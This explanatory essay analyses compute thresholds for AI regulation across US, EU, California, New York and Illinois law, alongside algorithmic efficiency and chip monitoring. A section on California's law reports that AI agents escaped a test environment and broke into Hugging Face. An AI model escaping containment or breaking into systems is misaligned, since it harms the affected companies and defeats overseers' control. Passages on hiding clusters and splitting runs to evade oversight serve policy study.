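A language model learns from text divided into *tokens*, short pieces that average about three-quarters of an English word. Training adjusts the model's weights, also called *parameters*. To predict the next token, a computer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. The usual estimate is therefore:

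training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and the formula counts only these *active* parameters. For a model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

This model would be well above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 but at only about a quarter of California's 10^26.

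A developer can check the result against hardware records by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the running time and the share of top speed they achieved. At 40 percent of top speed, 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about 35 days for this model. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission accepts either method and asks for an estimate accurate to within 30 percent. An error of that size matters only for models close to a threshold.

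The formula omits the arithmetic that compares tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. It also omits abandoned runs and the computation another model used to generate training text. The largest omission is usually the training that follows the main run. In *fine-tuning*, the developer trains the model further on selected examples. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces many answers, and the developer's software adjusts it towards the ones that score well.

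### Counting later training

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in pre-training, the main training run. The research linking compute to performance was based on pre-training, and later training usually took only around 1 percent as much compute, and at most about 14 percent in the large models they knew of. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, so a total that included fine-tuning would need repeated updates.

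Both the EU and California count more than the original training run toward their compute thresholds. A recital to the EU AI Act includes compute used for fine-tuning, generating synthetic data and any other activity meant to improve the model before release. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), California counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

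The wider count has held up better because reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of training. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 is over California's threshold, but the pre-training compute alone is under it. The wider count still measures how much compute was used, not how much it improved the model. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that enhancements made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, although they add little to the total.

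### The American order of 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first threshold, at 10^26 operations. Companies training a model above it had to tell the government about their plans, their protections for the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

The order gave no reason for either number. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, at about 2 × 10^25, so 10^26 was roughly five times the compute used for the largest well-known model. The government probably wanted to cover the next generation of models without affecting any company already in the market. It therefore based the threshold on existing products, as officials had done with computers in 2000, rather than on an estimate of how much compute would make a model dangerous.

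The order also required companies to report any computing cluster able to perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Officials could therefore use the reports to identify who had the means to cross the 10^26 threshold, much as they can count a country's centrifuges to estimate how fast it could enrich uranium.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The number survived in the diffusion rule, which never took effect, and in state law.

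### Europe's presumption

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with *systemic risk*. A model meets the legal test if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law treats training compute as evidence of such capabilities and presumes that a model has them if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. A provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it must prove this and the Commission can reject the argument.

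When negotiators agreed on the EU threshold in December 2023, the Commission said it covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. It argued that extra duties were reasonable because nobody yet understood the capabilities of such models well enough. Neither the EU nor the United States had evidence that models become dangerous at its threshold. Most of the tenfold difference between the two thresholds exists because the EU set its threshold just below the leading models and the United States set its above them.

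Under the Act, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, considering factors such as test results and the number of users. Unlike the general duty in US chemical law, this catch-all clause binds a provider only after the Commission has designated its model.

A much lower threshold triggers lighter duties. Under the 2025 guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider must document the model and have a copyright policy. The duties increase in steps, as they do across the categories for guarding plutonium.

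### The one-third rule

Many companies build products by modifying a model that someone else trained. If all of them took on the original developer's duties, thousands of small firms would have to assess systemic risks, but exempting them all would let a company retrain a model heavily without taking on any duties.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the model in the example above, the limit is 8 × 10^24 FLOP. A firm that fine-tunes it with 10^23 FLOP, about 0.4 percent of the original compute, remains only a user of the model, while a firm that uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP takes on the duties for systemic risk.

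Developers rarely publish the original model's training compute, so modifiers often do not know it. If they cannot estimate it either, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

The Commission acknowledged that few modifications were large enough to meet the test in 2025. A threshold set as a fraction has the advantage of rising with the size of models, but the same modification can then trigger duties on a small model and none on a large one. The rule does not settle what happens when several companies modify a model in turn. If three firms each add 30 percent of the original compute, they nearly double it, and on the simplest reading none becomes a provider. The toxin rules have the same weakness, because each scientist in a building can hold an exempt amount.

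New York's amended definition, published by the New York State Senate, counts a company as a frontier developer only if the company itself has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the 10^26 threshold. California's definition is similar. Under both, a firm that adds a little training to another company's huge model is not covered.

### California and the states that followed

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its 10^26 threshold comes from the federal order by way of SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. An early draft of SB 1047 also covered models trained with less compute if they could be expected to perform as well as a model trained at that threshold in 2024. Legislators later dropped this performance test. In his veto message, Newsom objected that smaller,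 specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same threshold and also has no performance test.

SB 53 sets two levels of obligation. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when it releases the model, tell the state about critical safety incidents (normally within 15 days), and respect protections for employees who raise concerns. Those developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk.

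The revenue test spares smaller companies the heavier duties, but it is a poor measure of danger, since a new laboratory with billions from investors and no product yet would fall below the revenue threshold. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators raised the figure from $100 million to address opponents' concerns. They also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and excluded models below the compute threshold.

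New York's original bill, as published by the State Senate, combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a compute cost of more than $100 million, calculated from average US cloud prices when training began. As chips get cheaper, developers can use more compute without meeting such a cost test. An H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed would take about 70 million hours to perform 10^26 operations, which would cost $140 million at $2 an hour but $70 million at $1. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, amendments replaced the cost-based definition of a large developer with California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

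Illinois followed in July 2026. Its law also uses the 10^26 threshold, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that, unlike the other two states, it requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits. The audits begin in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

| Law | Compute threshold | Second test | Status |
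|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | 10^26 (10^23 for biological data) | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25, rebuttable | None; the Commission can add models below the line | In force |
| California | 10^26 | $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | 10^26 | $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | In force from January 2027 |
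| Illinois | 10^26 | Audits and other heavier duties for large developers only | In force from January 2027, audits from 2028 |

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three state laws as essentially a national framework. If so, that framework depends on one training compute threshold, introduced without explanation by an order that has since been revoked.

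### The break-in that California's law missed

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) describes how California officials concluded that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, thought the governor should have signed SB 1047.

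It is less clear which part of the law failed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributed the gap to reliance on the 10^26 line. But SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its own developer can count without an injury, but only if it occurs outside tests designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that hurt nobody could therefore fall outside the definition, however much compute was used to train the model. Lowering the compute threshold alone would then have made no difference, and getting such incidents reported would require changing both the threshold and the definition.

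### Leading models below 10^26

In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, exceeded the training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. It expected other major laboratories to exceed it soon, but warned that efficiency gains could allow more capable models to fall below the threshold.

On 4 December 2026 McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, some with far less. These included some models that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement, also reports that McCandlish thought outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's compute, and that many recent gains had come from better algorithms.

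The word "most" in the disclosure allows for exceptions, and one commenter in a forum thread guessed that the largest Claude models were above the threshold (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). According to the same thread, McCandlish clarified that the figures include reinforcement learning and other later training. Figures for pre-training alone would have been of little use for estimating the total that counts under the law.

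Anthropic probably remains a covered developer if even one of its models is above 10^26 operations. But a model below that threshold is not a "frontier model" under California law, so the law doesn't require a report on it. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, but another company could publish nothing about a leading model and still comply. This gap is a serious failure in a law whose purpose, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), is to generate evidence about AI risks.

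Brookings' *What Is California’s AI Safety Law* reports a worry that SB 53 creates a "regulatory cliff", which would give companies a reason to stay below the threshold. There is no sign that Anthropic was keeping its models just under it. If it had been, the models would be slightly under 10^26, but McCandlish described some as far below. However, there are too few models and published figures to run the kind of test that economists used on air pollution permits.

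The episode also weakens the argument that outsiders can verify training compute. A cloud company that rents out the chips can do so, but public estimates for one of the world's leading developers were apparently too high, which made the law look broader than it was. Laboratories usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish accepted that publishing them had a drawback.

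### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently and so has more of them between the two thresholds. Outsiders cannot check that belief while the rivals keep their figures secret.

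David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that a lower threshold would burden smaller firms. The objection is sound on compute costs alone. A training run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million hours on H100 chips, or roughly $14 million at $2 an hour. Many more companies can afford that than the $140 million needed for 10^26 operations, and the price will keep falling. Large companies can also spread the cost of compliance over far more revenue, so the same rule may be harder for smaller competitors to meet.

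But Anthropic's proposal is for large developers. If the $500 million revenue test stayed in place, a start-up could train a model above 10^25 and still avoid the heavier duties. The objection would then apply only to companies that expect to pass $500 million soon, or to the lighter duties if legislators lowered the threshold for those too. Europe has used 10^25 without a revenue test, so Sacks's argument applies more strongly there.

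A better objection to a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is that it would also miss important models. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens for its V3 model, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of that threshold. The Carnegie Endowment noted that SB 53 would not cover DeepSeek's later models either, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American ones. Lowering the threshold tenfold to 10^25 would keep it useful for longer, but perhaps not much longer, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to train a capable model.

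The alternative is to define covered models by what they can do. McCandlish argued that regulators should consider a model's capabilities and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a training run. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that developers can increase capability without more training compute by letting a model reason for longer, sample many answers or use tools.

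A capability test would catch an efficient model that a compute test misses. But it can be run only once the model exists, so a developer would not know in advance which duties applied. Results also depend on who designs the test and how hard they try to draw out the model's abilities, and a company that wanted to stay outside the law's scope would have reason not to try hard. Heim and Koessler therefore preferred to use compute as a first filter and capability tests to determine what a developer must do next.

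A state could also combine the two approaches. It could keep a compute threshold so that developers know their duties early, and let an agency add any model that performs as well as those above the threshold. The text of the European Act already provides for this. SB 1047's abandoned test would have done something similar automatically, but it would have required each developer to predict how its model would compare with others.

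California may be moving away from thresholds for some duties. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), proposes baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing during training as well as before release, and power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It sets no new compute threshold. If the standards applied to every company, they would cover efficient models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, but the state would have to decide what it could reasonably ask of a firm with ten employees.

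### Who can change the numbers

The 2023 order directed the Secretary of Commerce to replace the initial figures and update them regularly. This would have been the quickest update procedure, but a new president was able to revoke the order in a day.

The European Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold through a *delegated act*, a legal measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. The AI Act requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Ansari still listed 10^25 as the threshold in September 2026.

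In California, only the Legislature can change the threshold. According to another California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation so that the law could keep up with the technology. Legislators removed that power in 2025, and it was needed within about a year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's financial regulator has broad authority to write rules under the state's law. But an agency cannot normally change a figure in a statute without specific permission, so the regulator probably cannot change the 10^26 threshold.

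California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* instead requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify it. All three criteria favour a test based on compute over one based on capability. The department must also ensure that the definition of a frontier model covers models at the frontier of AI development, and McCandlish's disclosure suggests that the current definition does not.

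The department can only recommend a new threshold to the Legislature. If the Legislature passed one in 2027, it would ordinarily take effect on 1 January 2028, more than a year after the break-in at Hugging Face.

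## What carries over to AI compute and what does not

Several plans for controlling AI borrow from nuclear law. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the researcher Haydn Belfield's proposal for an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, and a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites the START arms treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust.

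Ansari quotes one critic of the comparison, Milton Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would take total control of the world's distributed computers. Sara Hooker objects more narrowly that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, which makes fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker and Belfield could both be right, because she is criticising thresholds for training runs, while Belfield's agreement would control chips.

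### The same compute buys more each year

Nuclear thresholds age slowly because the physics does not change. The IAEA still plans inspections around figures from the 1960s, and the US Energy Department's own figure for plutonium differs by only a factor of two. The compute needed for a given AI capability, however, falls every year. Researchers call this *algorithmic progress*, although better training data accounts for much of it. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a tenfold fall takes:

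log 10 / log 3 = 1 / 0.477 ≈ 2.1 years

If training efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, then in about two years a developer could get from 10^25 FLOP what takes 10^26 today. The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered pre-training from 2012 to 2023. Most newer estimates are higher.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one capability score. Among Meta's Llama models, where each family is trained by the same methods, multiplying compute by 2.7 raised the score by about 0.168 points. The leading models gained 0.297 points a year beyond what their extra compute explained, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by about six each year. This estimate is fragile, because the multiplier would be four if it were based on one Llama family alone and twenty if it were based on another.

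*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) follows the least compute that any model has needed to reach a fixed level of capability. This is the most relevant measure for a compute threshold because it shows when developers can reach a known capability with less compute than the threshold. The paper estimates that this minimum fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, depending on how one averages the capability levels. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

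| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 1 year |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | 16- to 60-fold | 7 to 10 months |

Progress also seems to have sped up in 2026. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises an 11-week study of Anthropic by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, though Anthropic redacted much of the best evidence. METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the speedup, so a period of 2.1 years is probably too long for current conditions.

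A good reply to all this is that the efficiency gains may go mostly to those who already have a lot of compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for a measured 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. At small scales they could find less than 100-fold. They attribute most of the rest to two changes that help more as training runs grow. If they are right, a small group with a few hundred chips gains much less each year than the headline rates suggest.

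The evidence for this reply is extrapolated from small experiments to training runs about 100,000 times larger. Better data also helps small developers. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and better methods gave a 3.7-fold gain. If the two multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year. Even at that rate, a tenfold gain takes less than four years. The reply also doesn't apply to California's threshold, because the models that fell below it came from large developers, who get the full benefit of scale.

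### A past event with a product that anyone can copy

Inspectors can weigh plutonium years after a plant made it, but a training run leaves no comparable quantity to measure, only records and a file of model weights. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' own compute figures and had no independent technical way to check them.

Accounting for nuclear material can reveal a theft because the remaining stock is smaller, but copying a model leaves the original intact. Barnett estimates that the weights of the largest open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and notes that ordinary training already spreads copies across many chips and saves more along the way. No developer can prove to a rival government that it has deleted every copy. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run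 it. A government therefore has its best chance to restrict a dangerous model before the model exists.

Supporters of compute controls answer that chips are the counterpart of nuclear material, because they are physical and few firms can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines. This puts chip regulators in a stronger position than nuclear regulators, since many countries have uranium deposits. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips made so far, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest.

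This reply largely works for new chips, which officials could track from the factory. It is weaker for measuring what a chip does once installed. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and someone who controls the chip could interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, which is at least five and a half years in total. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, it would fall more than 400-fold in five and a half years.

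### How small a hidden cluster can be

Koopmanschap and Barten ask how well outsiders could find an undeclared cluster of chips, and how the answer changes as the cluster shrinks. The last two columns of the table below assume chips running at 40 percent of their top speed.

| H100s or equivalent | Power | What is visible outside | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
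| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant | 10 months | 1 month |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 8 years | 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 80 years | 8 years |

A data centre with 10,000 chips can be spotted in satellite images because its cooling equipment is far larger than a building of its size would normally need, but one with 1,000 chips looks like an ordinary building. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller data centres. Worldwide, there are an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough to visit, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of other businesses use that much power.

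For now, anyone who wants to reach 10^26 FLOP within a year needs a cluster roughly large enough for satellites to find. A tenfold gain in efficiency would let a cluster of 1,000 chips do the equivalent work in ten months. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden clusters is the part of an agreement most likely to fail as the threshold falls.

The 10,000-chip figure is uncertain because it rests on one open study, whose software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better. Detection would be harder if a government hid its chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody could then rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem with Iraq's undeclared sites before 1991.

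Mueller's objection applies most directly here, because a developer might not need one large cluster. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, though it is unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the leading ones. Barnett suggests limiting the memory or size of unmonitored clusters, but either limit would bring more ordinary computers under control, as Mueller predicts. The objection looks premature while the best models still need huge clusters, and it will become stronger with every gain in efficiency.

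### Gains after training

Uranium in a sealed container stays at the same enrichment between inspections, but a trained model can become more capable after its main training run. A reactor also uses up its uranium, whereas running a model consumes only electricity. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models that predicted text about equally well after pre-training but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a finished model improves further when it computes for longer on each question, and training compute does not include that work.

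The contrast with uranium is limited, because enriched uranium can also be processed further. Someone can feed it back into centrifuges, and enriching it to 20 percent takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Negotiators therefore limited Iran's centrifuges as well as its stock. AI law can do something similar. The EU and California already count later training, and Barnett argues that if a model becomes dangerous only with a great deal of extra computation, that computation may be feasible only on large clusters that officials already monitor.

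A compute threshold covers a few large users but not many small ones. A tonne of uranium can go through only one enrichment plant at a time, but a thousand companies can each improve their own copy of the same open model without coming near the threshold. The best of the resulting models may then spread as easily as the original.

### A line pushed up and down

Computer export limits only had to rise, because ordinary computers kept getting faster. AI thresholds face pressure to rise because cheaper chips bring small firms over them, and to fall because better algorithms let capable models stay under them. Ansari cites a study by Erben and colleagues that recommends raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, while Anthropic wants California's lowered from 10^26 to 10^25 for large developers.

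In the terms of the 1990s Stanford studies, the floor (what anyone can get) rises while the ceiling (what dangerous uses require) falls. Suppose an ordinary company can afford 10^24 FLOP and a dangerous capability takes 10^26. If affordable compute grows by 50% each year and nothing else changes, the gap closes in about 11 years. If the compute needed for the dangerous capability also falls by two-thirds each year, the gap closes in about three years.

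But the floor and the ceiling matter mainly for rules that deny people something. California requires developers to publish reports. A reporting duty can apply to a technology that many firms have, and a revenue test can spare small firms the heavier duties. A ban can't be adjusted in this way, and lowering its threshold far enough to catch every dangerous small model would, as a researcher quoted by Ansari warns, "significantly disrupt many non-nefarious academic and business AI use cases".

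### Pairing compute with another measure

Lawmakers have repaired some older thresholds by adding a second measure. Each limit on Iran's nuclear program would have been easy to get around without the others. An AI version could cap the speed of a cluster as well as the total compute for a training run. Koopmanschap and Barten compare two proposals that would both ban runs above 10^27 FLOP. Anthony Aguirre's would also cap clusters at 10^20 operations per second, and the one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues would cap them at 10^19. A cluster running at Aguirre's limit would take 116 days to reach 10^27 FLOP, and one running at Miotti's would take a little over three years. The lower cap gives other governments far more time to notice a banned run, as the limit on Iran's centrifuges did.

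Whether a cluster must meet both thresholds or just one matters as much as the numbers. President Biden's 2023 order required reports on clusters that both exceeded 10^20 operations per second and had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. A company could have avoided reporting by using slower networks, much as Nvidia avoided the 2022 chip rule by slowing the links between chips. Requiring reports on clusters that meet either test would close that gap but cover more harmless clusters.

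The second measure could also be closer to capability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers agree on limits based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Better models have lower perplexity. A more efficient algorithm can reach low perplexity with less compute, so perplexity reflects efficiency gains that a count of operations misses. It can also be used to track the pace of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous years.

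Kaplan (2026) objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning. This omission is large, since Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open models. If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the rate of progress.

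Developers could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that has infinite perplexity because it never writes the letter Z. They think auditors would notice anything so crude, but catching subtler tricks would require reading the training code and data. They still support the proposal as a start. A rule that applied to models exceeding either a compute threshold or a capability threshold would be harder to cheat than a rule with a single test, because a developer would have to evade both.

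### Deciding what to add together

US chemical rules add together all of a substance that a single accident could release. The natural AI equivalent is to add together all the compute used to produce one set of weights, regardless of who paid for it or where the chips were. This requires records that follow a model from one company to the next. The EU's one-third rule for modified models does not provide for such records, so several firms can each stay under the threshold even if their combined additions exceed it.

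If each cloud provider applied a rule on its own, splitting a training run between providers would defeat it. According to a RAND analysis cited by Ansari, training BLOOM, an open model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, could look like 58 separate runs of 10^22 FLOP. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim propose that providers count each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data. To catch a split run, the providers would also have to share their counts.

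*Distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one (the teacher), is harder to deal with. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with 3 percent of the compute. At the same ratio, a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP could be distilled into one trained with only 6 × 10^24, below both the Californian and European thresholds. Counting the teacher's compute would close this gap, but it would also catch thousands of small models trained on text from somebody else's large one. A narrower rule could count it only when the same company trained both models, which would at least cover a developer that kept its large model private and released the small one.

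### Tiers

Tiered thresholds weaken the incentive to stay just below any one of them, as they do in the rules for guarding nuclear material. For AI, they also keep a given capability regulated for longer. As algorithms improve, the capability takes less compute to reach, so it falls into lower tiers before it leaves the law altogether. The EU has thresholds at 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would stay above the lower threshold for about 4.2 years, whereas a single threshold at 10^25 would stop covering it almost at once.

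This helps only if the lower tier's duties are useful. Europe's documentation duty would reveal that a dangerous model exists but would not require anyone to test it.

Low thresholds are also hard to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a treaty proposal by Aaron Scher and colleagues that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, monitor it above 10^22, and monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s. The cluster limit is consistent with the training limits, since 16 H100s would need about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and five years to reach the ban. But satellites could not find 16 chips, so the monitoring tier would depend on owners declaring their chips and on officials tracking every new chip from the factory.

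### Powers to reach below the line

The European Commission's power to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP is the closest thing in AI law to a catch-all clause. An annex to the AI Act lists the factors the Commission must consider, including the model's size, training data, compute, test results and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Six months after a designation, a provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reassess it.

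This power could cover an efficient model that a compute threshold misses, such as DeepSeek's V3 or the Claude models below California's threshold. The main weakness of the general duty clause for chemicals is that it does little to help officials find dangerous sites. European officials avoid this problem because they can ask for the documents that providers of lower-tier models must keep.

Designation could come too late to be effective. The Commission needs evidence about a model before it can act, and much of that evidence appears only after release. If the developer has published the weights by then, a designation binds the developer but can't recall copies that others have downloaded. Officials may also hesitate to designate a model, because singling out one company's product is more open to dispute than applying a general numerical threshold.

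A clearer test would help with both problems. The ten best models were within about 0.2 points of one another on the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, or about four months of progress. Lawmakers could require the Commission to consider designating any model that close to the leader. A general score would still miss a specialised model, such as one trained on biological data, and a developer could hold back its best results until after release. The Commission would therefore still need to run its own tests and have the power to designate a model on other evidence.

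### Reviews on a timetable

The faster a threshold goes out of date, the more often it needs review. At a threefold change per year, a threshold would be off by a factor of three after one year and nine after two, the review interval for the US list of select agents. At Epoch AI's estimate of tenfold, the factors would be ten and a hundred. California's annual recommendations are frequent enough on the slower estimate, but the legislative step that follows them limits how quickly the threshold can change.

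An automatic formula would avoid the delay, but nobody knows what rate it should use. Epoch AI's interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold a year. After three years, a threshold of 10^26 would fall to about 10^25 at the lowest rate and below 10^21 at the highest, where it would cover the experiments of a small university group. The EU's law has no formula, as Ansari notes, and that was probably wise given this uncertainty.

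Reviewers could instead test the best models just below the threshold. If one of them can do what only models above the threshold could do when legislators set it, the threshold is too high. To choose which models to test, reviewers need compute figures that developers currently don't have to disclose. Requiring developers to report these figures privately, starting at perhaps a tenth of the main threshold, would be a small burden on them.

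Signs of sudden progress could also trigger an early review. In simulations, the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm 38 percent of the time, on average, when nothing had changed. That error rate is tolerable if an alarm only prompts officials to look at the evidence, but far too high if an alarm automatically changes the law. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how developers divide their compute. Reviewers could use these figures to check whether an alarm was real.

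Reviewing a threshold late does more harm with AI than with chemicals. Lowering a compute threshold can put new duties on the developer of an existing model, but it cannot recall copies that others already have. Barnett argues for acting early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. Acting early means covering more models that don't need regulating, which is easier to justify when the rule requires a report than when it imposes a ban.
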